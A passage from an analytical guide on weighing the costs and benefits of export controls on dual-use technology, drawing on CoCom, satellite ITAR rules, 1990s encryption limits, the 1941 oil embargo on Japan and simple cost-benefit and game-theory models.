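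As the list grew, the United States quarrelled more with its allies. The most serious dispute was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies working on the project. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts, and the Soviet Union was hardly affected.

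### Whether CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union worked hard to evade CoCom, which suggests that the controls had an effect. The KGB set up a special directorate in 1963 to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were doing so around the world, some sixty of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. The Soviet Union would have had less reason to do this if it could have bought everything openly. The submarine propellers also had to wait for the milling machines, which is further evidence.

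But the KGB often succeeded. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviets had. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In 1978, however, a Pentagon official had estimated the lead at two to five years. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted tighter controls, so neither deserves much confidence.

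CoCom probably did slow the Soviet Union, mainly by denying it particular items that every capable supplier refused to sell. The evidence that it held back whole fields is weaker, because the Soviet economy made such poor use of the technology it did obtain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that restrictions at chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target adapts. An official proposing one should therefore say how long it is likely to last and set a date to review it.

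### Denying access

Denial is the simplest form of restriction. A government acting alone needs a monopoly on the technology, and Gallagher and colleagues found that such monopolies rarely last. A group of allies can succeed if it has a significant lead and its members agree that the danger justifies the lost trade. If rivals also make the technology, they have to join as well.

Nuclear technology shows why a restriction's success also depends on suppliers outside it. Of the fourteen or more transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology in Kroenig's dataset, only two came from countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time. Some of the transfers took place before the group existed, so the low count is not clear evidence that it restrained its members. China and Pakistan, neither of which was then a member, made most of the later transfers. The group may have restrained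 its members without stopping buyers who could go elsewhere.

A government may also have to choose between aims. The United States would need China's help to keep hypersonic technology from spreading to more countries, but China is less likely to help while the United States is trying to deny technology to China. Gallagher and colleagues consider it counterproductive to pursue both aims at once.

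Denial also requires a definition of the technology that does not restrict harmless customers. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to restrict "intrusion software", which can break into computers. When the United States tried to apply the rule, companies objected so strongly that it withdrew its version and renegotiated the wording. The 2017 revision was narrower and had more exemptions, including some for researchers looking for security flaws. Proposals to restrict 3D printers failed in the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2014 and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016.

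Denial is therefore most suitable for an identifiable item with few suppliers, all of them willing to cooperate, and little civilian demand.

### Performance thresholds

A performance threshold allows sales below a stated level and requires a licence above it. It spares most ordinary trade, and exporters can easily tell whether it applies to them. But regulators can easily set it at a level that soon becomes obsolete.

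In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers using speed thresholds, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules introduced in January 1996, exporters selling to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, or above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer was fast enough to come under the rules. By early 2002 the government had raised the limit for these countries to 190,000 MTOPS, which for military buyers was equivalent to doubling it every eleven months for six years.

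How long a threshold lasts depends on how far above ordinary products it starts. If it begins at k times the performance of an ordinary machine, and performance doubles every d years, ordinary machines will reach it after

T = d × log₂ k

years. With performance doubling every eighteen months, a threshold at eight times the ordinary level lasts four and a half years. Setting it at sixteen times the ordinary level gains only another eighteen months, and leaves more of the powerful machines unrestricted in the meantime.

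Buyers could also connect several permitted computers to do the work of a restricted one. Montgomery describes the controls on both high-performance computing and encryption as failures. Lewis recalls that in the early 2000s Commerce Department officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in processors, and he thinks the effort encouraged China to build its own chip industry.

A performance threshold makes sense if the danger increases with performance, ordinary products are well below the threshold, buyers gain little by combining weaker products, and officials can revise it quickly. It is a poor choice when the harm requires only a fixed level of performance, because ordinary products will eventually reach that level and raising the threshold will then permit the harm.

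### Monitoring how buyers use the product

End-use monitoring allows a sale on condition that the supplier can check what the buyer does with the product. In 1970 Britain asked for American approval to sell fast computers with American parts to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed the sale. The State and Treasury Departments and the White House science office thought Britain's proposed safeguards would sufficiently reduce the risk that the institute would use the computers to design missiles, and President Nixon eventually agreed.

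A few large machines at a known site are good candidates for monitoring, especially if they need regular service from the seller. Small items are much harder to follow because buyers can resell them or hide behind front companies. American officials say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to learn what it has been doing. Montgomery suggests that the cheapest improvement may be to help countries that can use the latest technology but have weak export controls, since smugglers often send goods through these countries.

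Monitoring also works only if inspectors can recognise forbidden use. This is easier with a printer that makes parts of a particular shape than with a computer that might be running any program.

### Building security into the product

Manufacturers can sometimes design a product so that it won't work for a dangerous use. Satellite navigation receivers are an old example. A receiver that works at great speed and height could guide a missile, so export rules treated such receivers as sensitive. Manufacturers commonly designed ordinary receivers to stop working above about 18 kilometres and 1,000 knots, limits that don't affect drivers or hikers.

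This approach works best when the dangerous use differs clearly from normal use, a few manufacturers dominate the market, and the feature is hard to remove. A skilled engineer can build a navigation receiver without the limit, so the feature mainly stops those who have to buy one ready-made. Gallagher and colleagues regard similar limits in software as speculative.

Montgomery recommends building in security early to minimise future costs. If the manufacturer waits until the product is popular, millions of unrestricted copies may already be in use. Hidden controls can also damage trust, and foreign customers may buy from a competitor if they suspect that the seller's government can switch off the seller's products.

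### Agreeing on rules of use

Governments can also let a technology spread but agree to ban certain uses of it. The main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear programmes, in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty despite the Cold War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

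Gallagher and colleagues judge that this cooperative approach has been weaker than some people wanted, but more stable and successful than attempts to deny conventional military technology. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can find, while CoCom had to deal with thousands of products, many of them in everyday civilian use. Suppliers also supplemented the treaty with their own export controls, so the approach did not rely on cooperation alone.

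Rules of use are worth trying when the parties fear the same outcome and can detect cheating. They are also an option when it is too late to keep the technology from a rival. That is why Gallagher and colleagues favour arms control and confidence-building for the hypersonic weapons of the United States, Russia and China. However, negotiations can take years, and governments may still disagree about how to respond to violations.

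## Counting what a restriction costs

Officials hear most about lost sales, because exporters know roughly what they lose and complain about it. Other people may lose as much without noticing, such as the patients of a foreign hospital that never gets a better scanner. An estimate based on complaints will leave these people out, and it may overstate the losses of exporters, who have a reason to exaggerate.

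### The list of costs

| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it | Why officials miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and the research they fund | Exporters and their suppliers | Compare sales and research spending with those of similar firms outside the rule | Firms can report bids they lost, but not customers who never called |
| Compliance and enforcement | Exporters, especially small ones, and taxpayers | Add up staff time, legal fees and days of waiting | Each agency looks only at its own budget |
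| Substitutes developed by the target | Exporters in later years, and officials whose next restriction will be weaker | Compare the target's own production with its earlier trend | The substitutes appear years after the decision |
| Retaliation | Often firms in unrelated industries | Count the shipments and approvals that the target holds up | Licensing officers do not deal with those industries |
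| Lost civilian benefits abroad | Foreign patients, farmers and manufacturers | Estimate how much worse or dearer the next best product is | Foreign users have no vote |
| Slower science | Universities, and eventually everyone who would have used the results | Count dropped projects and unfilled posts | A project that never starts leaves no record |
| Lost leverage and insight | Diplomats and intelligence agencies | List the site visits, service contracts and reports that would end | Nobody puts a price on them, and many are secret |

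Lost sales usually overstate what the exporting country loses. If a firm misses a $10 million sale of a machine that costs $9 million to build, and can put its workers and materials to other uses, the country loses about $1 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, written in 2000, therefore tried to measure the lost gains from trade, for buyers as well as sellers. Its estimate for recent American controls ran from $500 million to $14 billion, so the cost was highly uncertain. Slower long-run growth could add to that cost, but it is even harder to estimate.

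Officials also risk counting research twice. A firm's lost profit already includes the money it would have spent on research, so they should add only the benefit the research would have brought to other people. It is uncertain whether restrictions lead firms to cut research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites one analysis predicting that lost revenue would shrink the research budgets of American chip companies, and another that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms.

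When a restricted country develops substitutes, only the extra effort that the restriction provokes counts as a cost of the restriction. Bown suggests in *Export Controls* (2020) that American threats to cut off the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei may have pushed Beijing into a more aggressive industrial policy. But China published Made in China 2025, its plan for technological advancement, three years before the United States moved to cut off ZTE in 2018. China also spent decades trying to make its own semiconductors and jet engines, with limited progress, according to CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020).

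Companies from allied countries also look for substitutes. In 2025 Washington withdrew a standing permission that had let the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. According to Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, both were testing Chinese equipment by August 2026, though neither had decided to use it on a large scale.

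Unclear rules can cost companies sales even when the government would have allowed them. CNAS reports that the American chipmaker Micron waited for decisions on its licence applications while several American competitors kept selling because their lawyers had read the same rules differently.

A sale that an exporter loses to a restriction may go to an ally. If a French firm takes an order that an American firm had to turn down, the United States bears most of the cost, the alliance as a whole bears little, and the target still gets the product. Bown warns that governments can misuse export controls to shift income from one ally to another.

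Stopping sales also ends any leverage or insight the supplier gained from them. The official should check whether anyone ever used either one before counting their loss against the restriction.

The hardest part is deciding how much of a loss the restriction caused. In the CSIS essay that argued for chokepoints, James Lewis says that tight controls after the Toshiba affair drove most American machine-tool makers out of business. But the industry was already losing to Japan before those controls, which is why the US government began limiting machine-tool imports in 1986.

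### Commercial satellites

In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from its munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the looser rules for dual-use goods. The government then accused two American satellite companies of helping Chinese engineers find out why their rockets had failed, help that might also have improved China's missiles. Congress responded by returning satellites to ITAR from 1999.

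The best evidence on the cost comes from a compulsory government survey of 202 companies and business units, reported in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Respondents said that ITAR had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020) points out that this was about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue, or 17 per cent of its foreign sales.

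The government refused only about 1 per cent of licence applications, so most of the damage came from delay. A company needed an agreement from the State Department before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one grew from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Compliance also cost the industry $49 million a year. These costs ranged from about 1 per cent of foreign sales for the largest contractors to nearly 8 per cent for the smallest suppliers.

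A later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), put lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put them at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the rate in the 2007 survey.

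Critics of the rules also pointed to the American share of the world market, which fell on every measure, but by very different amounts. The last row below comes from Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006), which reported figures from the think tank CSIS.

| Measure of the American share | Source | Before the 1999 change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | Air Force Research Laboratory | 63% | 42% |
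| Commercial communications satellites launched | Air Force Research Laboratory | 84% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | Air Force Research Laboratory | 72% | 62% |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | Satellite Today | 83% | 50% |

The ten-point fall in the American share of geostationary satellites is probably the fairest measure. The earlier American shares in the broader counts were unusually high because American firms built most of the satellites for large low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s.

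The world market for making satellites was worth about $10 billion a year from 2002 to 2006. If ITAR caused the whole 21-point fall in revenue share, the loss was $2.1 billion a year, close to the trade association's figure. But companies reported losing only $588 million a year in sales to ITAR, a little over a quarter of that amount, and some of those sales were of products other than satellites. The true figure could be higher, since the survey left out market opportunities that never became a definite sale.

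Hoffner gives several reasons to doubt that ITAR caused most of the decline. Companies record satellite revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites ordered under the earlier munitions rules. The telecoms crash and the 2001 recession also hit American firms hard. By 2013 the American share of revenue had reached 69 per cent, although ITAR still applied. CNAS, however, puts the share at less than half in 2012, so whether it recovered may depend on the figures used.

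Foreign governments had their own reasons to compete. CSIS's *Preserving America’s Strength in Satellite Technology* says that Europe, Japan, China and India subsidised satellite industries out of national pride and to avoid an American monopoly.

Reformers often cited European satellites sold as "ITAR-free", meaning without American parts that needed a munitions licence. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing them in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the line by 2013. The State Department found that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along, because several American suppliers had neglected to get licences.

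Parts makers may have suffered more lasting harm. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security that European customers, afraid of ITAR, had asked local suppliers to design equivalents of its products. Those suppliers could then sell to more countries than the parts maker could, and they also competed with it in the United States.

The effect on research was mixed. The space companies in the 2007 study increased their research spending by 23 per cent between 2003 and 2006. They spent about 5 per cent of their sales on research, so at that rate the lost sales would have funded about $29 million of research a year, compared with the $2.2 billion they spent. But American manufacturers had introduced no new basic satellite model since 1999, while European ones had introduced three.

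In the 2014 study, 28 per cent of the universities that used the export control system had changed their research spending because of it, compared with 9 per cent of companies. One university said it could no longer launch educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners abroad did not want to deal with ITAR.

ITAR probably caused less than half of the fall in market share. Its costs were fairly small for the industry as a whole but much heavier for small suppliers.

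### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the mid-1990s anyone could import encryption products into the United States, but the State Department had to approve exports of those on the munitions list. The National Academies called this process potentially "time-consuming and cumbersome". The only products companies could export easily were those with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

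Industry's best-known estimate of the cost came from a study sponsored by thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. It forecast that American firms would lose up to 30 per cent of $200 billion in expected computer system sales in 2000, which a newspaper reported as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). The forecast assumed that customers would reject whole computer systems because of their encryption. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* then described the $60 billion as a possible loss to encryption manufacturers, a far smaller industry.

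The government's study, by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), was more cautious and put no dollar value on lost sales. *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996) says that controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the market's growth. Some foreign products also gave less protection than their makers advertised, so customers who avoided American software did not always get an equal substitute. The NSA had an interest too, since weak encryption made foreign communications easier for it to read.

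Nobody could test the forecast for 2000, because the government relaxed the rules first. From the end of 1998 companies could export 56-bit products almost anywhere, and stronger ones to banks, health organisations and online merchants in many countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Further changes in January 2000 seem to have satisfied industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). Lewis says foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended. That may be true of specialised security products, but American companies still dominated the market for browsers and operating systems in 2000, so the loss was probably far below 30 per cent of computer sales.

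A different cost appeared fifteen years later. To comply with the export rules, American companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers into their browsers and web servers. Many servers went on supporting these ciphers after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed how to exploit them in an attack called FREAK:

1. The attacker intercepts a browser's request for a secure connection and changes it into a request for export-grade encryption.
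2. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key, which many browsers accept because of a programming error.
3. The attacker breaks the key, which took the researchers about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.
4. The attacker can now read or alter what passes between the browser and the server. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once exposed many visitors.

The NSA's website was vulnerable. Two months later researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on encryption keys, which affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. In 2016 another team published DROWN, which used export-grade ciphers in an obsolete protocol to break modern connections. About a third of secure web servers were vulnerable to it.

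Nobody would have built these ciphers into browsers and servers without the export rules. But the attacks also depended on programming errors, or on site owners who had left old settings on long after the rules changed. There is no good estimate of how much damage the attacks did. The people at risk included Americans whom the restriction was supposed to protect, and an estimate of lost sales would not have counted that risk.

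### What exporters reported in 2026

American exporters now complain mostly about delay, as the satellite makers did. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed exporters in July 2026 and got 31 responses. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 95 per cent named long licence reviews as a challenge. Two-thirds had licences pending for at least three months, and 31 per cent had waited one to two years.

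About 82 per cent of companies said that suppliers outside the United States had products comparable to the items in their pending licences, and most of these companies said that both Chinese and other foreign suppliers had them. Because of delays, 73 per cent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55 per cent to other foreign competitors. Over a third had lost at least tens of millions of dollars, and 27 per cent reported Chinese retaliation in their sector, including over approvals for rare earths.

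These respondents are exporters who would gain from faster licences, and they themselves judged which foreign products were comparable. There were also very few of them. Zheng doesn't say how many companies answered the questions about substitutes and losses, but every percentage fits a group of eleven. If there were eleven, 82 per cent is nine companies and 27 per cent is three. Khalid writes that the finding applies to four out of five pending applications, but the figure is a share of companies, and a company may have many applications.

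Other evidence supports the complaint about delay. Zheng cites official figures showing that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, CSIS surveyed technology exporters in early 2026 and also received 31 usable responses, mostly from large semiconductor firms. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, and 54 per cent said they had lost business. CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that it reached respondents through trade associations with an interest in the outcome. In a US-China Business Council survey of its members, around 40 per cent of companies reported negative effects from export controls.

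An official should separate the cost of a rule from the cost of running it badly. More licensing officers could shorten the wait for items the government is willing to license. But some of the delay may be deliberate. Several firms told CSIS that licences for China seemed to be stuck at the last stage until senior officials decided on a policy. If so, those firms are facing an unannounced ban, and more staff would not help.

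### When a restriction causes instability

A restriction meant to prevent instability can also cause it, and even a small increase in the risk of war would outweigh the restriction's other costs. If a restriction raised the yearly chance of a $5 trillion war by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $5 billion a year, more than eight times what American space companies said they were losing to ITAR. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so the official has to judge whether the restriction could plausibly cause it.

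The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a state's expectations about future trade affect whether it fights. Liberals have long held that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it, while realists reply that dependence on foreign goods makes a state insecure. Copeland thinks either can be right. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may fight while it still has the strength.

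A simple version of the idea gives the expected value of staying at peace as

V = p × B − (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the harm of being cut off. Suppose B is 100, C is 200, and the state expects war to leave it 20 worse off. If p is 0.9, peace is worth 70. If p is 0.5, peace is worth −50, and war looks better. The state becomes willing to fight once p falls below 0.6, even if nobody has yet stopped a single shipment.

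Copeland's theory therefore implies that a narrow restriction may do little harm if the target believes other trade will continue, but a lot if the target expects more restrictions to follow. Since control lists have tended to grow, the target may find it hard to believe a promise to keep this one short.

Japan in 1941 is the most famous example. It bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to buy oil. Japan had perhaps two years' supply in reserve, and less if it fought. It could surrender its gains in China, let its navy run out of fuel, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering with its advance.

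Historians disagree about how much the embargo explains. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied with Germany and Italy in 1940. On 2 July 1941, before the freeze, its leaders approved an advance to the south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. They had another reason not to wait, because they knew that a huge American shipbuilding programme would soon leave their navy far behind. On this view, the embargo mainly affected the timing, and continued sales would have fuelled Japan's conquests.

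Copeland argues that Japan's leaders had feared for their trade since the early 1930s, when the United States and the European empires raised barriers against foreign goods, and that this fear helped to drive Japan's expansion in the first place. Critics answer that other countries also lost trade in the Depression without invading their neighbours, so the Japanese army's ambitions must be part of the explanation. The embargo very probably hastened the attack, but it is much less clear that Japan would have stayed at peace without it.

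Most export controls are far milder than the oil embargo, which threatened to immobilise a navy by a date its admirals could calculate. An official who fears a similar reaction should ask whether the target country could survive without the item, how soon its supply would run out, and whether it could get more by force.

Some analysts apply this reasoning to Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* raises the possibility that American controls will make China less dependent on Taiwanese chips while the United States remains dependent on them. Chinese leaders might then conclude that a war over Taiwan would hurt the United States more than China, and become more willing to start one.

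There are several replies. The controls cover only some chips, and Taiwan also makes many older ones for cars and industrial machinery. China would still risk sanctions and the loss of much of its other trade if it invaded. It was also trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls, so the controls can have caused only part of any fall in its dependence on Taiwanese chips. And China threatened Taiwan in the 1950s, before Taiwan had a chip industry, and has refrained from invading for many reasons besides chips.

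A version closer to Copeland's theory is that China might attack because it badly needs the chips it can no longer buy. But a captured chip factory would soon stop working without foreign machines, materials and engineers, unlike the oil wells that Japan could capture and repair. This version also conflicts with the argument about reduced dependence. The less China needs Taiwan's chips, the less it has to lose from a war, but the less reason it has to seize the factories. An official who counts both dangers in full is assuming both that China has found a substitute for Taiwan's chips and that it has not.

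## Weighing likelihood against cost

The official now has estimates of how likely the harm is, how much of it a delay would avert, and what the restriction would cost. A restriction is worth its cost when

P × H × r > C

P is the likelihood that the recipient will use the technology in a destabilising way if the government does nothing. H is the harm that would result, measured in money, and r is the share of that harm that the restriction would avert by delaying the recipient. C is the full cost of the restriction, including any extra risk of war it creates.

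In the invented example, the chain of steps from obtaining the technology to destabilising use gave a P of 0.04. A two-year delay averted a fifth of the exposure, so r is 0.2. Suppose the harm would come to $2,000 billion and the restriction would cost $25 billion. The expected benefit is then 0.04 × $2,000 billion × 0.2, or $16 billion, so the restriction fails. But changing a single estimate can reverse the result:

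| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Worth $25 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 billion | No |
| The chance of transformation is 0.5, not 0.25, so P is 0.08 | $32 billion | Yes |
| A countermeasure arrives in year 6, not year 12, so r is 0.5 | $40 billion | Yes |
| The same determination drives both adoption and transformation, so P is 0.064 | $25.6 billion | Barely |
| The recipient has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the technology, so r is 0.13 | About $10.6 billion | No |

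In the fourth row, the decision changes only because the official has stopped treating two related steps as independent, not because anyone has learned something new about the rival.

The estimates also have to cover the same period. If P covers ten years and C covers one, the official will compare a ten-year benefit of $16 billion with a one-year cost of $2.5 billion and approve a restriction that should be rejected. Another mistake is to lower P because the restriction will make the technology harder to get, and then multiply by r, which already accounts for that effect.

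### Break-even figures

Instead of asking whether the restriction passes, the official can ask what P would have to be for it to break even:

break-even P = C / (H × r) = 25 / (2,000 × 0.2) = 6.25 per cent

If P stays at 0.04, the harm at which the restriction breaks even is

break-even H = C / (P × r) = 25 / (0.04 × 0.2) = $3,125 billion

These figures are more useful than a point estimate because nobody knows P very precisely. If officials' estimates range from 3 to 5 per cent, they don't need to settle on one, because the restriction fails at all of them. If the estimates range from 2 to 15 per cent, the disagreement matters and is worth more work. An expert who refuses to estimate P may still be willing to say whether it is greater than one in sixteen. People who dislike putting a price on a war can use the break-even harm, asking whether the feared event would be worse than losing about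 a tenth of America's annual economic output.

Cost estimates can be just as uncertain. *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, forecast that American firms would lose between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in export sales over five years, depending on how strict the new controls were. Using those figures as C, with the rest of the example unchanged, gives a break-even probability of 3.5 to 14 per cent. Lost sales are also usually much larger than the loss to the country.

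The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for Congress, says that the cost and delay that controls impose on weapons programmes are "probably impossible to quantify", but judges that the delay can matter a great deal. It suggests that without export controls, Iraq might have built nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and South Africa might have built dozens of bombs instead of six and been less willing to give them up.

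The Iraqi example shows a weakness of r, which is an average share of exposure and so weights every year equally. A delay that covers a crisis is worth far more than one that covers ten quiet years. If a crisis is foreseeable, the official should estimate r separately for the crisis years. The objection about quantification is weaker against the break-even method, which doesn't require a precise P. Even an official who refuses to estimate anything must approve or reject the restriction, and either decision implies a view about whether P is above the break-even figure.

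### When blocking a transfer pays the leader

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, ask when a technologically advanced country would want to block a transfer even if blocking cost it nothing. Their model has two countries with equal resources, a leader and a laggard. The leader gets more out of its resources because it has better dual-use technology, which helps it make both consumer goods ("butter") and weapons ("guns"). The game has two stages:

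1. The leader offers its technology or withholds it, and the laggard accepts or refuses. The transfer happens only if both agree.
2. Each country divides its resources between butter and guns at the same time as the other.

With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own butter. Otherwise they fight over all the butter, and each wins a share equal to its share of the guns. If Xᵢ is country i's butter and Gᵢ its guns, its expected payoff is

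σXᵢ + (1 − σ) × Gᵢ / (G₁ + G₂) × (X₁ + X₂)

The laggard always gains from better technology, so it always accepts. The leader can gain or lose, because a more productive laggard can make more butter, some of which the leader might win, but both countries also build more guns. If the laggard's technology is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) of the leader's level, the laggard makes only guns, because it gains more by seizing butter than by producing it. A small improvement then goes entirely into guns, and the leader loses. Above that level, the laggard also makes butter, and the leader gains from further improvements.

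A transfer is usually a large jump, so the leader has to compare its payoff before and after. In an example where the leader's technology is at 100 and conflict is certain, the formulas give the leader about 54 if it blocks the transfer and 50 if it shares everything with a laggard that starts at 10, so it blocks. If the laggard starts at 20, the leader gets 42 by blocking and 50 by sharing, so it shares. The leader switches from blocking to sharing when the laggard's starting level rises above 12.5.

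Blocking therefore benefits the leader when the gap is wide, and does so more often when peace is insecure or the laggard has little absorption capacity. With an even chance of peace, the dividing line falls from 12.5 to about 5, and the leader shares with all but the most backward laggards. If conflict is certain and the laggard could reach only 60 per cent of the leader's level, the dividing line rises to 22.5. If the laggard could reach no more than a third of that level, the leader never gains by sharing.

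That last result does not contradict the earlier finding that a recipient with little absorption capacity is less dangerous, because the two involve absorbing different things. In the model, the technology raises the productivity of a whole economy, and a laggard that absorbs only a little of it stays so poor that it puts all its resources into arms. An official deciding whether to restrict a drone guidance module has the narrower question of whether the recipient could get it to work.

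The model shows when a leader has a motive to block a transfer, but not whether a particular restriction is worthwhile. It assumes that blocking is free, complete and permanent, and that the laggard has no other supplier. It also fixes the chance of conflict, so a laggard that expects to be cut off never becomes more likely to fight, although it might under Copeland's theory. The dividing line depends on simple assumptions about production. Camacho and his co-authors note that if butter becomes harder to make as a country makes more of it, the leader may lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology.

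A test of the theory used patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018 as a stand-in for technology transfers, and sanctions as a stand-in for potential conflict. Sanctions alone made no clear difference to the number of patents. But where sanctions were in place between a leader and a laggard, fewer patents were filed across the border when the gap between them was wide, and more were filed when the laggard had greater absorption capacity.

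This is fairly weak support. Companies decide where to file patents, so a low number doesn't mean a government blocked anything. The laggard's own patent count is also used to measure both the gap and absorption capacity. When the researchers compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries, the effect of absorption capacity was no longer statistically significant. In another test, they defined the leaders as the top ten inventors, which include China. That test therefore doesn't treat American transfers to China as going from a leader to a laggard, although the paper opens with the rivalry between the two countries.

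### What governments have to consider

American law lists the factors officials must consider but gives no formula for weighing them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a policy of using export controls only after "full consideration" of their impact on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy. The Act also states that one country's controls are less effective when the item is widely available abroad.

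Section 1758 of the Act covers "emerging and foundational technologies". According to the U.S. Code, officials who identify them must take into account

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology,
- how controls might affect its development in the United States, and
- how effectively controls would limit its spread to other countries.

The first and third factors help to estimate r, and the second is part of C. P and H enter only through the requirement that the technology be "essential to the national security of the United States". Bown points out that Congress left the administration to decide what that phrase meant and which technologies were emerging or foundational. The Commerce Department later stopped trying to tell those two kinds apart because the effort had delayed some controls. It now calls them all "Section 1758 technologies" but still applies the three factors,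 according to *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement look for dual-use items that are major or key elements in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. They also consider whether buyers can get the item outside the group, whether governments can specify it clearly and objectively and control its export effectively, and whether another supplier group already covers it. These criteria bear on P and r but leave out cost. Members can still raise cost in negotiations, since adding any item requires consensus.

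A listing may also commit a member to less than it seems to, because each government still makes its own licensing decisions and can go on approving most of its exports of the listed item. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, think this discretion often makes it politically easy to add technologies.

The European Union began with fewer questions. In October 2023 the European Commission named ten technology areas critical to economic security and chose four for immediate risk assessment with the member states: advanced semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. It considered how far each area could transform the economy, whether civilian technology might have military uses, and whether governments could use it to violate human rights. It was reasonable to leave cost until later, because the Commission was not yet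 deciding what to restrict. The four areas are far too broad to be entries on a control list.

### Whether American rules must pass a cost-benefit test

No one outside the executive branch can easily force American export rules to pass a cost-benefit test. The "full consideration" requirement is a statement of policy. Congress used the same words in the Export Administration Act of 1979, yet the Pentagon still tried to restrict ordinary personal computers in the 1980s.

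The 2018 Act also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies ask for public comments and lets courts review their decisions. This exemption continues an older one. The Administrative Conference of the United States concluded that licensing decisions under the earlier law were "final and unreviewable". Before changing the regulations, the president must still notify two congressional committees and explain the reasons for the change. Section 1758 also requires a public comment period when officials identify emerging and foundational technologies.

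Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules. It generally exempts military and foreign affairs rules, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods, so it covers dual-use controls. The White House supervises the assessment, and the order does not give companies a right to sue if the assessment is poor.

A January rule on exports of AI chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) suggests how little analysis the public may see. The Bureau of Industry and Security classed the rule as significant under the 1993 order, but the only burden it quantified was paperwork. It expected companies to submit a hundred more licence applications, adding about 28 hours of paperwork a year. It didn't estimate the change in sales or military risk. Because the rule didn't require public comment, the bureau didn't have to analyse the effect on small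 businesses.

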